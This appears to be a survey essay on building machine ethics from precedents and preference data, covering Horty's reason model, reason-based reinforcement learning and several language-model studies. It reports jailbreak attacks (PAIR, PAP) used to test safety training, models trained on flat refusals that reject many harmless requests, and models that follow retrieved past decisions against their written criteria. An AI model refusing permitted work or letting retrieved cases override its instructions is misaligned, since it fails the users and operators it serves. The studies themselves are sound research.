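The robot can't accept Carl's refusal, because the only possible reason for accepting it is his understanding, and danger outweighed understanding in Adam's case. The robot also can't cite yesterday's refusal alone as its reason for notifying Carl's doctor, because understanding outweighed a refusal the day before in Beth's case. It has to cite the danger.

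In Dora's case, the robot may notify because of the danger, which no case has ranked below any other reason. It may instead accept her refusal because of the nausea, or because of the nausea and her understanding together. Adam's drug didn't make him sick, so his case ranks danger above understanding but not above either of these reasons. Lawyers would call it distinguishing a precedent if the robot accepted Dora's refusal because of this difference.

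The nurse's decision about Dora also becomes a precedent, and the stated reason determines how many conflicts it settles. The five factors can produce 21 conflicts, counting every combination with at least one factor on each side. Adam's and Beth's cases settle six of them. If the nurse accepts Dora's refusal because of her understanding and the nausea together, the number settled rises to seven. If the nurse notifies the doctor because of the danger, it rises to 14, since danger then outranks everything that could favour accepting.

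### What the stated reason adds

A more cautious way to use precedents ignores the reasons for past decisions. A precedent decides a new case only if every difference between the two makes the new case at least as strong for the same outcome. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls this a fortiori reasoning. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* notes that it is equivalent to Horty's model if the reason for each decision includes every factor in its favour. Under this rule, Carl's case would be open, because somebody will see him before morning, so the case for notifying is weaker in that respect than it was with Adam. Adam's and Beth's cases would settle only three of the 21 conflicts.

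The most cautious principle for the Andersons' driving cases copies each case's differentials as minimums, so applying it is also a fortiori reasoning. Treated the same way, MedEthEx's four training cases settle 16 of its 18 possible cases. The other two, in which a less than fully autonomous refusal leads to some or severe harm but no loss of benefit, need the program's further generalisation. If the ethicist had said that the harm in the chemotherapy training case was reason enough to try again, that case would have settled these two as well. MedEthEx's success is therefore weaker evidence for learning a principle than it first appears.

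Precedent helps less in the driving cases, which don't settle whether a car should swerve to spare a pedestrian. GenEth's principle produces a tie on that question, and designers could mistake it for a real moral tie. Designers who work from precedents at least know that no authority has ranked the reasons for and against swerving.

Relying on stated reasons has a weakness, because people have to agree on the reasons as well as the verdicts. Jonsen and Toulmin's commissioners often agreed only on the verdict. If one nurse would notify Adam's doctor because of the danger, and another because of the danger and the long night alone, they agree about Adam but not about Carl. The safest record would contain only the longer reason, or every factor in favour if the nurses can't agree on anything shorter. But such a record would lose much of the coverage that stated reasons provide.

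Collections of cases can also be inconsistent from the start, for instance if two nurses decide without knowing about each other's cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one precedent requires a verdict for the plaintiff and another requires a verdict for the defendant. Its logic uses the dates of the decisions and the hierarchy of the courts to settle such conflicts. A care home could similarly let a doctor's decision prevail over a nurse's.

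Horty's test compares decisions two at a time, so it doesn't rule out cycles. Suppose four decisions, each about a case with only two factors, rank danger above understanding, understanding above yesterday's refusal, yesterday's refusal above nausea, and nausea above danger. No two of these decisions contradict each other. If all four factors are present, both outcomes are allowed, since the robot can combine the two factors favoring either outcome into a new reason. In a learned preference, by contrast, a cycle makes a sorting routine's result depend on the starting order.

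However, the model decides between only two outcomes, and the Andersons' eldercare robot has six actions. Collecting separate precedents for each of the 15 pairs of actions could produce a cycle, in which notifying is preferred to accepting a delay, accepting a delay to recharging, and recharging to notifying.

### Building a machine's ethics piecemeal

*Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024) describes two usual ways to give an AI system norms. Designers can write the norms by hand in a logical language, or the system can learn them from data. Each approach lacks a desirable property, such as scalability or transparency, and Thoelke considers Horty's model a suitable basis for combining the two approaches. The system would learn norms from decisions about cases, as in machine learning, but anyone could read the resulting ranking of reasons.

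Ilaria Canavotto and Horty have proposed building machine ethics this way. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) describes a body of norms that grows piecemeal as many people make decisions, each responding to particular circumstances. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues 2023) includes a summary of Canavotto's work with Horty and Eric Pacuit, which suggests a robot childminder as a possible application.

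One of Horty's examples would suit such a robot. Jo lets her daughter Emma stay up and watch television because Emma is now nine. Emma has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks the other parent, Jack, for the same thing. Max has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack refuses because of the homework. Under a strict rule that children aged nine or over may stay up, Jack would have had to agree. On Horty's model he may refuse, because Emma had done her homework and so Jo never ranked age above unfinished homework. He couldn't have given the unfinished dinner as his reason, since Jo let Emma stay up without finishing hers.

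A robot childminder that kept both decisions could apply them to a visiting cousin. If she is ten, has done her homework and has left her dinner, it must let her stay up. If a parent objected, it could explain that Jo had ranked age above an unfinished dinner. Every step in this explanation comes from somebody with the authority to decide. One of GenEth's clauses implies that staying in lane should outweigh any amount of harm to people, but nobody decided that.

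The parents need not agree on a general theory, or even share values. Each decides cases as they come up, within the limits set by the other's earlier decisions. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts in the same way, as gradually producing a shared ranking of reasons. This seems a fairer way to combine several people's judgements than a majority vote on every dilemma, because each person has to respect the reasons the others have given.

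However, the result depends on who decides first. If Jack had been at home on the first night, he might have refused Emma because of her dinner, and Jo couldn't then have used age as a reason to allow television to a child in the same position. A bad early decision also binds everyone until somebody with the authority to overrule it does so. In GenEth, by contrast, the ethicist can withdraw a verdict and have the program learn again from the rest.

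The open questions are a greater problem for a robot than for a court. A judge who finds that the precedents allow either outcome uses her own judgement, which is the freedom Horty wants to preserve. A robot has no such judgement. A robot childminder can telephone a parent, and each answer leaves fewer questions open, but a car with a pedestrian in its lane can't wait for an answer. The car's designers would have to ask for the missing decisions in advance, which requires much the same search for likely conflicts as the Andersons' method.

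### Agents that a judge corrects with reasons

A robot could also learn from what people say after it has made a mistake. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) apply Horty's logic of reasons to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They add a "shield" that removes actions contrary to the agent's duties, and the agent takes whichever remaining action best serves its task. They don't reward the agent for moral behaviour, because this would require putting a number on how morally good each action is.

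The example is a grid with land in the north and south, water in between, and a narrow bridge. The agent has to deliver a package from north to south as fast as possible. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto an occupied bridge square, it pushes the person there into the water.

In these situations, the agent should wait if a person is on the bridge, and it should rescue anyone who is drowning. These two rules conflict when someone on the bridge blocks the only way to a drowning person.

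The agent begins with no rules and no ranking, and repeats these steps:

1. It notes the morally relevant facts, such as that a person is drowning, and finds the rules that apply.
2. If it can't follow all of them, it follows the higher-ranked ones. If the ranking doesn't settle the matter, it picks one consistent set of duties at random.
3. The shield removes every action that isn't a first step towards fulfilling those duties, and the agent chooses from the rest.
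4. If the action was wrong, a "moral judge" names the duty that the agent should have fulfilled and the fact that was the reason for it.
5. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it is new, and ranks it above all the rules it was following.

Suppose the agent knows both rules but hasn't ranked them. In the dilemma, it happens to choose to wait, and the shield stops it from going south. The judge reports that the agent should have rescued the person, because the person was drowning. After this one correction, the agent ranks rescuing above waiting wherever on the grid the two conflict. People naturally criticise each other in the same way, by saying what should have been done and why.

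Baum and colleagues call an action justified in the internal sense if the agent's reasons favour it. Whether those reasons are good depends on the judge. They do not claim that pushing somebody off a bridge to reach a drowning person is right.

The last step of the procedure has a flaw that doesn't appear in their example. Suppose the agent knows only the rule about waiting. One person is on the bridge, and another is about to drown near the northern shore, where the agent could save them without crossing. The agent stands still, and the judge reports that it should have attempted a rescue. The agent adds a rule about rescuing and ranks it above waiting, because waiting was the duty it was following. But nobody has compared the two duties, which didn't conflict in this case because the agent could have fulfilled both. When they do conflict, the agent will push the person off the bridge.

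A judge who thinks this is wrong will correct the agent, which will then also rank waiting above rescuing. Because the procedure never deletes a ranking, each rule now outranks the other. In Horty's logic, the two rules then defeat each other, so neither duty binds the agent in the dilemma. Baum and colleagues foresee that human judges may contradict themselves and leave that problem to future work, but this judge has been consistent. The agent could avoid the problem by ranking a new rule only above the rules it conflicts with in that situation.

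The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first working version and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. The agent learned its reasons from the judge's corrections and behaved as the resulting duties required. Dargasz also compared it with agents that receive separate rewards for delivering packages and for moral behaviour, and found support for the reason-based design. One advantage Dargasz discusses is that the agent's moral priorities aren't tied to one version of the environment.

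These results are promising but limited, because the judge in the tests was a program with its own rules. The agent recovered reasons that somebody had already written down, which a programmer could have copied into it directly. The method would be more useful with human judges who can recognise a mistake but couldn't have listed the rules beforehand. Dargasz also says the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities needs scrutiny. Nobody in the thesis's bridge world can get out of the water unaided, so pushing one person in to reach another puts a second life at risk. An agent that ranks rescuing above waiting does so whether it is likely to save both people or neither.

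The agent may also fulfil a duty in a way the judge didn't mean, because the judge's correction names the duty but doesn't define it. Even the two versions of the bridge example define the duty to people on the bridge differently. In 2024 it was to wait, and in 2025 it was not to push anyone into the water. An agent that follows somebody across at a safe distance violates the 2024 duty but fulfils the 2025 one.

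The duty to rescue is harder to define. In the 2024 design, an action is compatible with rescuing if it is the first step of any sequence that ends in a rescue. If the drowning person is three steps away and can hold out for ten, standing still for a moment passes this test, though a human judge would probably object at once. Dargasz treats rescuing as a task, for which the agent can train a separate neural network, and uses a shield for the duty not to push people. The agent then learns to carry out the rescue, but a judge may still think it took too long or chose a bad route.

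Under the 2024 update rule, the agent couldn't learn from that complaint. The judge would report that the agent should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent already has this rule and was following it, so the update could only rank the rule above itself.

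## Learning preferences statistically from many comparisons

Companies that build language models also learn from judged pairs, on a much larger scale than the Andersons. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A program then fits a score to each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people pick. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

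### One score for each option

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If option a has the score s(a) and option b has the score s(b), then

probability that a person prefers a to b = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Suppose a patient has refused a drug, and a robot can notify a doctor (score 2), remind the patient again (1) or recharge (0). The formula predicts that 73% of people prefer notifying to reminding, 73% prefer reminding to recharging, and 88% prefer notifying to recharging.

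The program picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. It does this by minimizing a total penalty, to which each choice adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. If 73 of 100 people prefer notifying to reminding, equal scores give a total penalty of 100 × 0.69 = 69. Scoring notifying 1 point higher gives 73 × 0.31 + 27 × 1.31 = 58, which is about as low as the total can go. In practice a neural network computes the score from the text of an answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

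Scores are ordinary numbers, so they always yield a complete and transitive order, without the gaps and cycles of the eldercare principle. But if people's preferences form a cycle, the scores can't represent it. Suppose two thirds of people prefer waiting to charging, two thirds prefer going round to waiting, and two thirds prefer charging to going round. The best fit gives all three actions the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

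Scores record the size of a majority, which the Andersons' cases leave out. A 51% vote produces a gap of 0.04 between two options' scores, and a 99% vote produces a gap of 4.6. However, the gap measures how reliably people agree, and they may agree almost unanimously about something trivial. Nearly everyone would want a robot to bring water in a clean cup, while people might split evenly over whether it should report a refused heart drug. This doesn't matter if the robot only ranks its options, but if it adds up scores over time or averages them over possible outcomes, as reinforcement learning does, the choice of cup counts for far more than the decision about the drug.

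A single score also needn't correspond to any duty. Notifying might score 2 because it prevents harm, or because the people comparing the options liked the polite wording of the message. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. A score fitted to such choices rewards assertiveness and grammar, and no one can tell this from the score alone.

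### Separate scores for separate values

One remedy is to learn a score for each value and then how much weight each value gets. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency.

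The weights mean little without the units. If somebody measured fuel in units four times as large, the sustainability scores would be −0.5 and −0.3. The same weights would then give −4.1 and −4.5, and the driver would take the city route.

Their method has two steps. In the first, the program learns a score for each value from comparisons on that value alone, such as how much more sustainable one route is than another. It needs the size of the difference because a weighted sum treats the scores as amounts, and knowing only that one route is more sustainable just ranks them. In the second step, the program observes an agent's behaviour and infers the weights behind it. It guesses some weights, works out what an agent with those weights would do, and adjusts them until the predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour.

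Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, meaning good practice and proper equipment, against "proximity", meaning saving lives above all else. The program learned the two scores from 10,000 comparisons. In the other, drivers cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network and care to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Here the program learned from 7,000 comparisons for each value. The last column below gives the share of 1,000 random pairs on which the learned preferences matched the agent's true ones.

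| Task and values | True weights | Learned weights | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire: professionalism, proximity | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| Roads: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| Roads: the same values | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The learned weights for the firefighters are almost exact. For some drivers they are clearly wrong, although the program reproduced every driver's choice of route. It gave sustainability a weight of 0.148 for one driver who cares nothing about it. This happened because fast roads also save fuel in this network, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. The mistake would show up on a new road that saved fuel but took longer.

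These conditions are favourable because the program received exact numerical comparisons, computed from the true scores, and the agents' full patterns of behaviour rather than a sample. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate each option on a scale instead, but they haven't tried the method on real data about sequences of decisions.

The values resemble the Andersons' duties in that people name them beforehand, so neither program discovers a value that nobody thought of. But GenEth's ethicist enters the degree of harm or autonomy directly, while this program infers it from comparisons. That seems an improvement, since two people who disagree about whether to report a refusal may still agree about which action respects the patient's wishes more.

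The weighted sum is a step backwards for cases like MedEthEx's, where a fully autonomous refusal is meant to be final. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit that the linear form limits which value systems they can represent. They criticise the Andersons' approach for assuming that everyone shares the same preferences between actions. Their method learns separate weights for each agent, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise gives each agent positive weights that add up to 1. Learning individual weights is useful for a route planner, but the weights describe what somebody values, so a planner would ignore other people's safety if the driver gave it no weight.

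### When a duty and a surface trait go together

The problem on the Shanghai roads was that two values nearly always favoured the same choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) creates this situation deliberately to test whether language models shown a person's choices learn the value behind them or a superficial trait correlated with it.

The values include six of Ross's prima facie duties (all but gratitude) and five values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and universalism. The traits are 20 pairs of opposites that crowdworkers rated as shallow and fairly neutral, such as formal and informal address.

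In one example, a user chooses between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. One tries to avoid harming people and adapts to its user, while the other corrects its past errors and always behaves the same way. The model is shown the user choosing the first tool every time. The test question then swaps the traits, so the harm-avoiding tool always behaves the same way and the error-correcting tool adapts. The model will predict the harm-avoiding tool if it has learned that the user prefers the duty to avoid harm, or the error-correcting tool if it has learned that the user prefers adaptability.

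Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 such combinations in eight fields, including healthcare and law. For each one, they showed the model 5, 20 or 40 choices and then asked ten test questions, one at a time. The table gives the share of answers that followed the value. They also tested asking the models to reason step by step and explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Plain question | Told to follow the value |
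|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The average rate for the plain question was 0.30, and every model did worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Tradition (0.51) and universalism (0.42) had the highest rates, and fidelity and self-improvement had the lowest. All nine models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

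A score of 0.30 isn't clearly bad. The choices fit both explanations perfectly, and somebody who has picked the adaptive tool 40 times may well want an adaptive tool. Ashkinaze and colleagues grant that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. Their checks with people don't show what a person would infer, because the participants who predicted the user's choice (correctly in 91% of trials) already knew which value the user preferred. The last column is harder to excuse, because there the models had instructions to follow the value and still mostly followed the trait. Models were accurate when told which values were involved, so their difficulty seems to be working out the value from the choices.

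The most useful finding for teaching duties by cases is that the number of examples made almost no difference. The rate was 0.31 with the fewest choices and 0.30 with 20 or 40. If a duty and a trait always occur together, adding more cases of the same kind won't show which one matters, but a single case that separates them could.

GenEth avoids the crudest form of this mistake because its principle can't depend on formality unless somebody makes formality a feature. But the mistake can still occur between two features on the list, as when MedEthEx's built-in bias led it to attribute the preference to harm rather than benefit in the chemotherapy case. The language models also had a bias, which favoured the trait.

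### Written principles extracted from choices

Someone who suspects that a score depends on the wrong trait can try to put the pattern behind the choices into words. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis and colleagues reverse the process and recover a list from existing choices:

1. A language model sees two answers and people's choice between them, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
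2. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons, and reports which answer it favours or that it isn't relevant.
4. The program drops principles that apply to less than 10% of comparisons or that don't help to predict the choices, and keeps those with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect predictions.

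The test is whether a language model that has only the finished list can predict choices it hasn't seen. On ordinary preferences, success proves little because the model can do well while ignoring the list. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice in a set of human judgements, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. Given principles drawn from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of 65 new ones, against 27% without the list. With 324 comparisons for drawing the principles and 324 for testing them, the figures were 61% and 34%, so the list does carry information. GPT-3.5, given the same lists, did no better than chance.

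Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles is not by itself a rule for deciding. Suppose a judge is told to prefer accurate, brief and polite answers, and must choose between one that is only accurate and one that is brief and polite but inaccurate. A majority vote of the principles picks the inaccurate answer. A rule that follows whichever principle has the best record may pick the accurate one. A language model given the list will choose by some standard of its own. Ross's list of duties also lacks a rule for deciding, and the Andersons set out to supply one in the form of a learned principle.

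Clifford and colleagues measured how much depends on the missing rule, using three collections of human preferences and six set-ups of language models. A model that read the extracted list reproduced 64.5% of new choices, and a majority vote of the same principles reproduced 60.7%, where random guessing would reproduce 50%. The two methods gave the same answer only 73% of the time. When two different models applied the same principle and both classed it as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when one model applied it twice.

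They then had a model rewrite weak principles after seeing where they succeeded and failed. The majority vote's accuracy rose to 64.6%, nearly level with the model's 65.5%, and the two agreed 78% of the time. This helps anyone who wants decisions they can check, because a vote is easy to inspect. But about a third of the choices remain unexplained, perhaps partly because the people who made them disagreed. Clifford and colleagues also found that quite different lists of principles can reproduce the choices about equally well, so a list that predicts people's choices may not contain their reasons.

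### Combining cases with written principles

If models interpret a written principle differently, examples of its use might clarify what it means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) makes this argument by comparing AI models to judges. A model told to be just must infer what "just" means from its training data, and its developers can't predict how it will apply the word in a new situation. Cases have their own limitation, because they don't specify which of their similarities to a new situation matter.

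Caputo proposes combining two ideas from legal theory. Ronald Dworkin thought that judges should read past decisions in light of the moral principles that best justify them. Cass Sunstein stresses that people can agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on why, as Jonsen and Toulmin's commissioners did. Under Caputo's proposal, members of the public would choose principles, a language model would invent cases that test them, and the same people would say how each principle applies. When people with different principles reached the same verdict on a case, the machine would treat that verdict as fixed.

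Some conflicts would still need principles about principles. Dworkin's example is that political decisions should mostly follow majority opinion, but much less when basic rights are at stake. Caputo wants models to have such higher principles but admits it isn't clear how to put them in.

The essay contains no experiments, and Caputo wrote most of it in 2024. Its case for combining the two seems sound, because each supplies something the other lacks, but the proposed procedure is less convincing. Caputo argues that letting experts choose which details of a case to vary narrows the range of views, and would stop them from doing so. But the language model would then choose the details, and nobody would get to judge those it never varied. Verdicts without agreed reasons would also settle fewer new cases, as with the nurses' precedents.

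Feng and colleagues had already begun to collect cases with experts, as they describe in *Case Repositories* (2023). They took questions from an internet forum for legal advice and from published case studies, and wrote several kinds of reply that an AI system might give, from a warning to a specific answer. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, in groups of three or four. The experts discussed which reply was appropriate and which details of the case this depended on. For a question about a mobile game company, one such detail was whether the game operates in states with privacy laws. A language model then varied each case by changing these details, and members of the public judged the replies.

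This is close to how GenEth's ethicist adds features, except that the details stay in ordinary language and nobody assigns them numbers. Varying one detail at a time separates considerations that would otherwise appear together, which the Deep Value Benchmark suggests a learner needs. When Caputo described the project, nobody had trained a model on the repository, so its effect on a model's behaviour was unknown.

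### Training on cases and safety codes

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared detailed safety codes, which spell out rules for each kind of harmful request, with a brief code illustrated by cases. A language model wrote out its reasoning about harmful requests under one or the other, and the researchers trained two small models on the results. The table shows how often the trained models complied with harmful requests disguised by two automatic attacks, PAIR and PAP.

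| Training | Llama 3 8B: PAIR | Llama 3 8B: PAP | Deepthought 8B: PAIR | Deepthought 8B: PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Flat refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed codes | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Brief code with cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| Brief code with cases, reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Cases did better than detailed codes in every column. Flat refusals protected Deepthought best but led it to reject many harmless requests. Before training, Llama answered 88.0% of the harmless requests in a standard test. This fell to 85.2% after training on cases and rose to 89.1% with reinforcement learning.

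Jin and colleagues conclude that illustrative cases are preferable to long lists of rules. However, the models that got cases also got a much shorter code. Showing which change helped would require also testing a short code without cases. The reinforcement learning also gives little reason to think that the models learned to reason from precedent. A model lost a point for complying with a harmful request, got nothing for a bare refusal, and gained a point for a refusal with any reasoning, whether or not a case supported it.

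### Past decisions in a language model's prompt

A simpler arrangement needs no training. A refund desk, for example, can look up similar past decisions and show them to a language model along with the written policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how those past decisions affect the model's own. They paraphrased nine public policies, from companies such as Airbnb and Apple, and wrote 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

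In one request, a guest wants money back because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. Yao and colleagues showed the model this request with three near-copies of it. In some near-copies the policy clearly called for approval, for instance because the flat had no running water. In others it called for denial, for instance because the guests had left the tap running. The researchers then changed the recorded decisions and the facts separately. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests when it saw no past cases, and otherwise the following shares:

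| Recorded decision | Past cases that merit approval | Past cases that merit denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39 points on average. The effect fell to 22 points with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the outcome should depend on the written criteria, and to 29 points with an instruction not to rely on past decisions.

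Following the recorded decisions can make sense. If a company has refunded guests with weaker complaints, it has some reason to refund this one, and if it has refused guests with stronger complaints, it has some reason to refuse. Those are the cells with 76.7% and 6.4%, so DeepSeek's answers look roughly like a fortiori reasoning from precedent. But the model had instructions to apply the written criteria, and the recorded decisions broke those criteria in both cells. A care home might welcome this behaviour if it wants its nurses' decisions to bind a machine, but would not if it keeps the old decisions only as illustrations.

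The result in the middle row is harder to defend. A case with no recorded decision isn't a precedent, yet DeepSeek approved fewer requests after seeing strong cases of this kind than after seeing weak ones. Ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a flat with no water at all. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model infers from the stronger cases what the request lacks or whether those cases raise its standard for approval.

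They repeated the experiment with six other models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions when given the same near-copies, with an effect of 11 to 28 points. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no such effect. But all six models approved less often when given undecided cases that merited approval than when given undecided cases that merited denial. The difference was 13 to 41 points across two sets of near-copies.

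The effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek depended on how closely the cases resembled the request. When the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect shrank to 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When a keyword search chose the cases from a store, reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 25 points towards the wrong decisions. Most of the cases the search found were near-copies of the request, which a real archive would rarely contain, but the shift was still 16 points after the researchers removed them.

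Even correct precedents could make a model's decisions worse. Three people who hadn't seen the recorded decisions judged 40 of the requests from the policies alone and settled on an answer for each. GPT-6.1 Sol matched their answers 95% of the time when it saw no past cases. With retrieved cases and their correct decisions, its agreement fell by 15 percentage points, and Opus's fell by 20. The policies didn't directly settle most of these requests, so the human answers are judgement calls. The requests were also close calls for DeepSeek, and this may exaggerate or understate the effects on other models. Yao and colleagues advise operators to run the same swaps on their own policies and archives, and to repeat them whenever they change the model.
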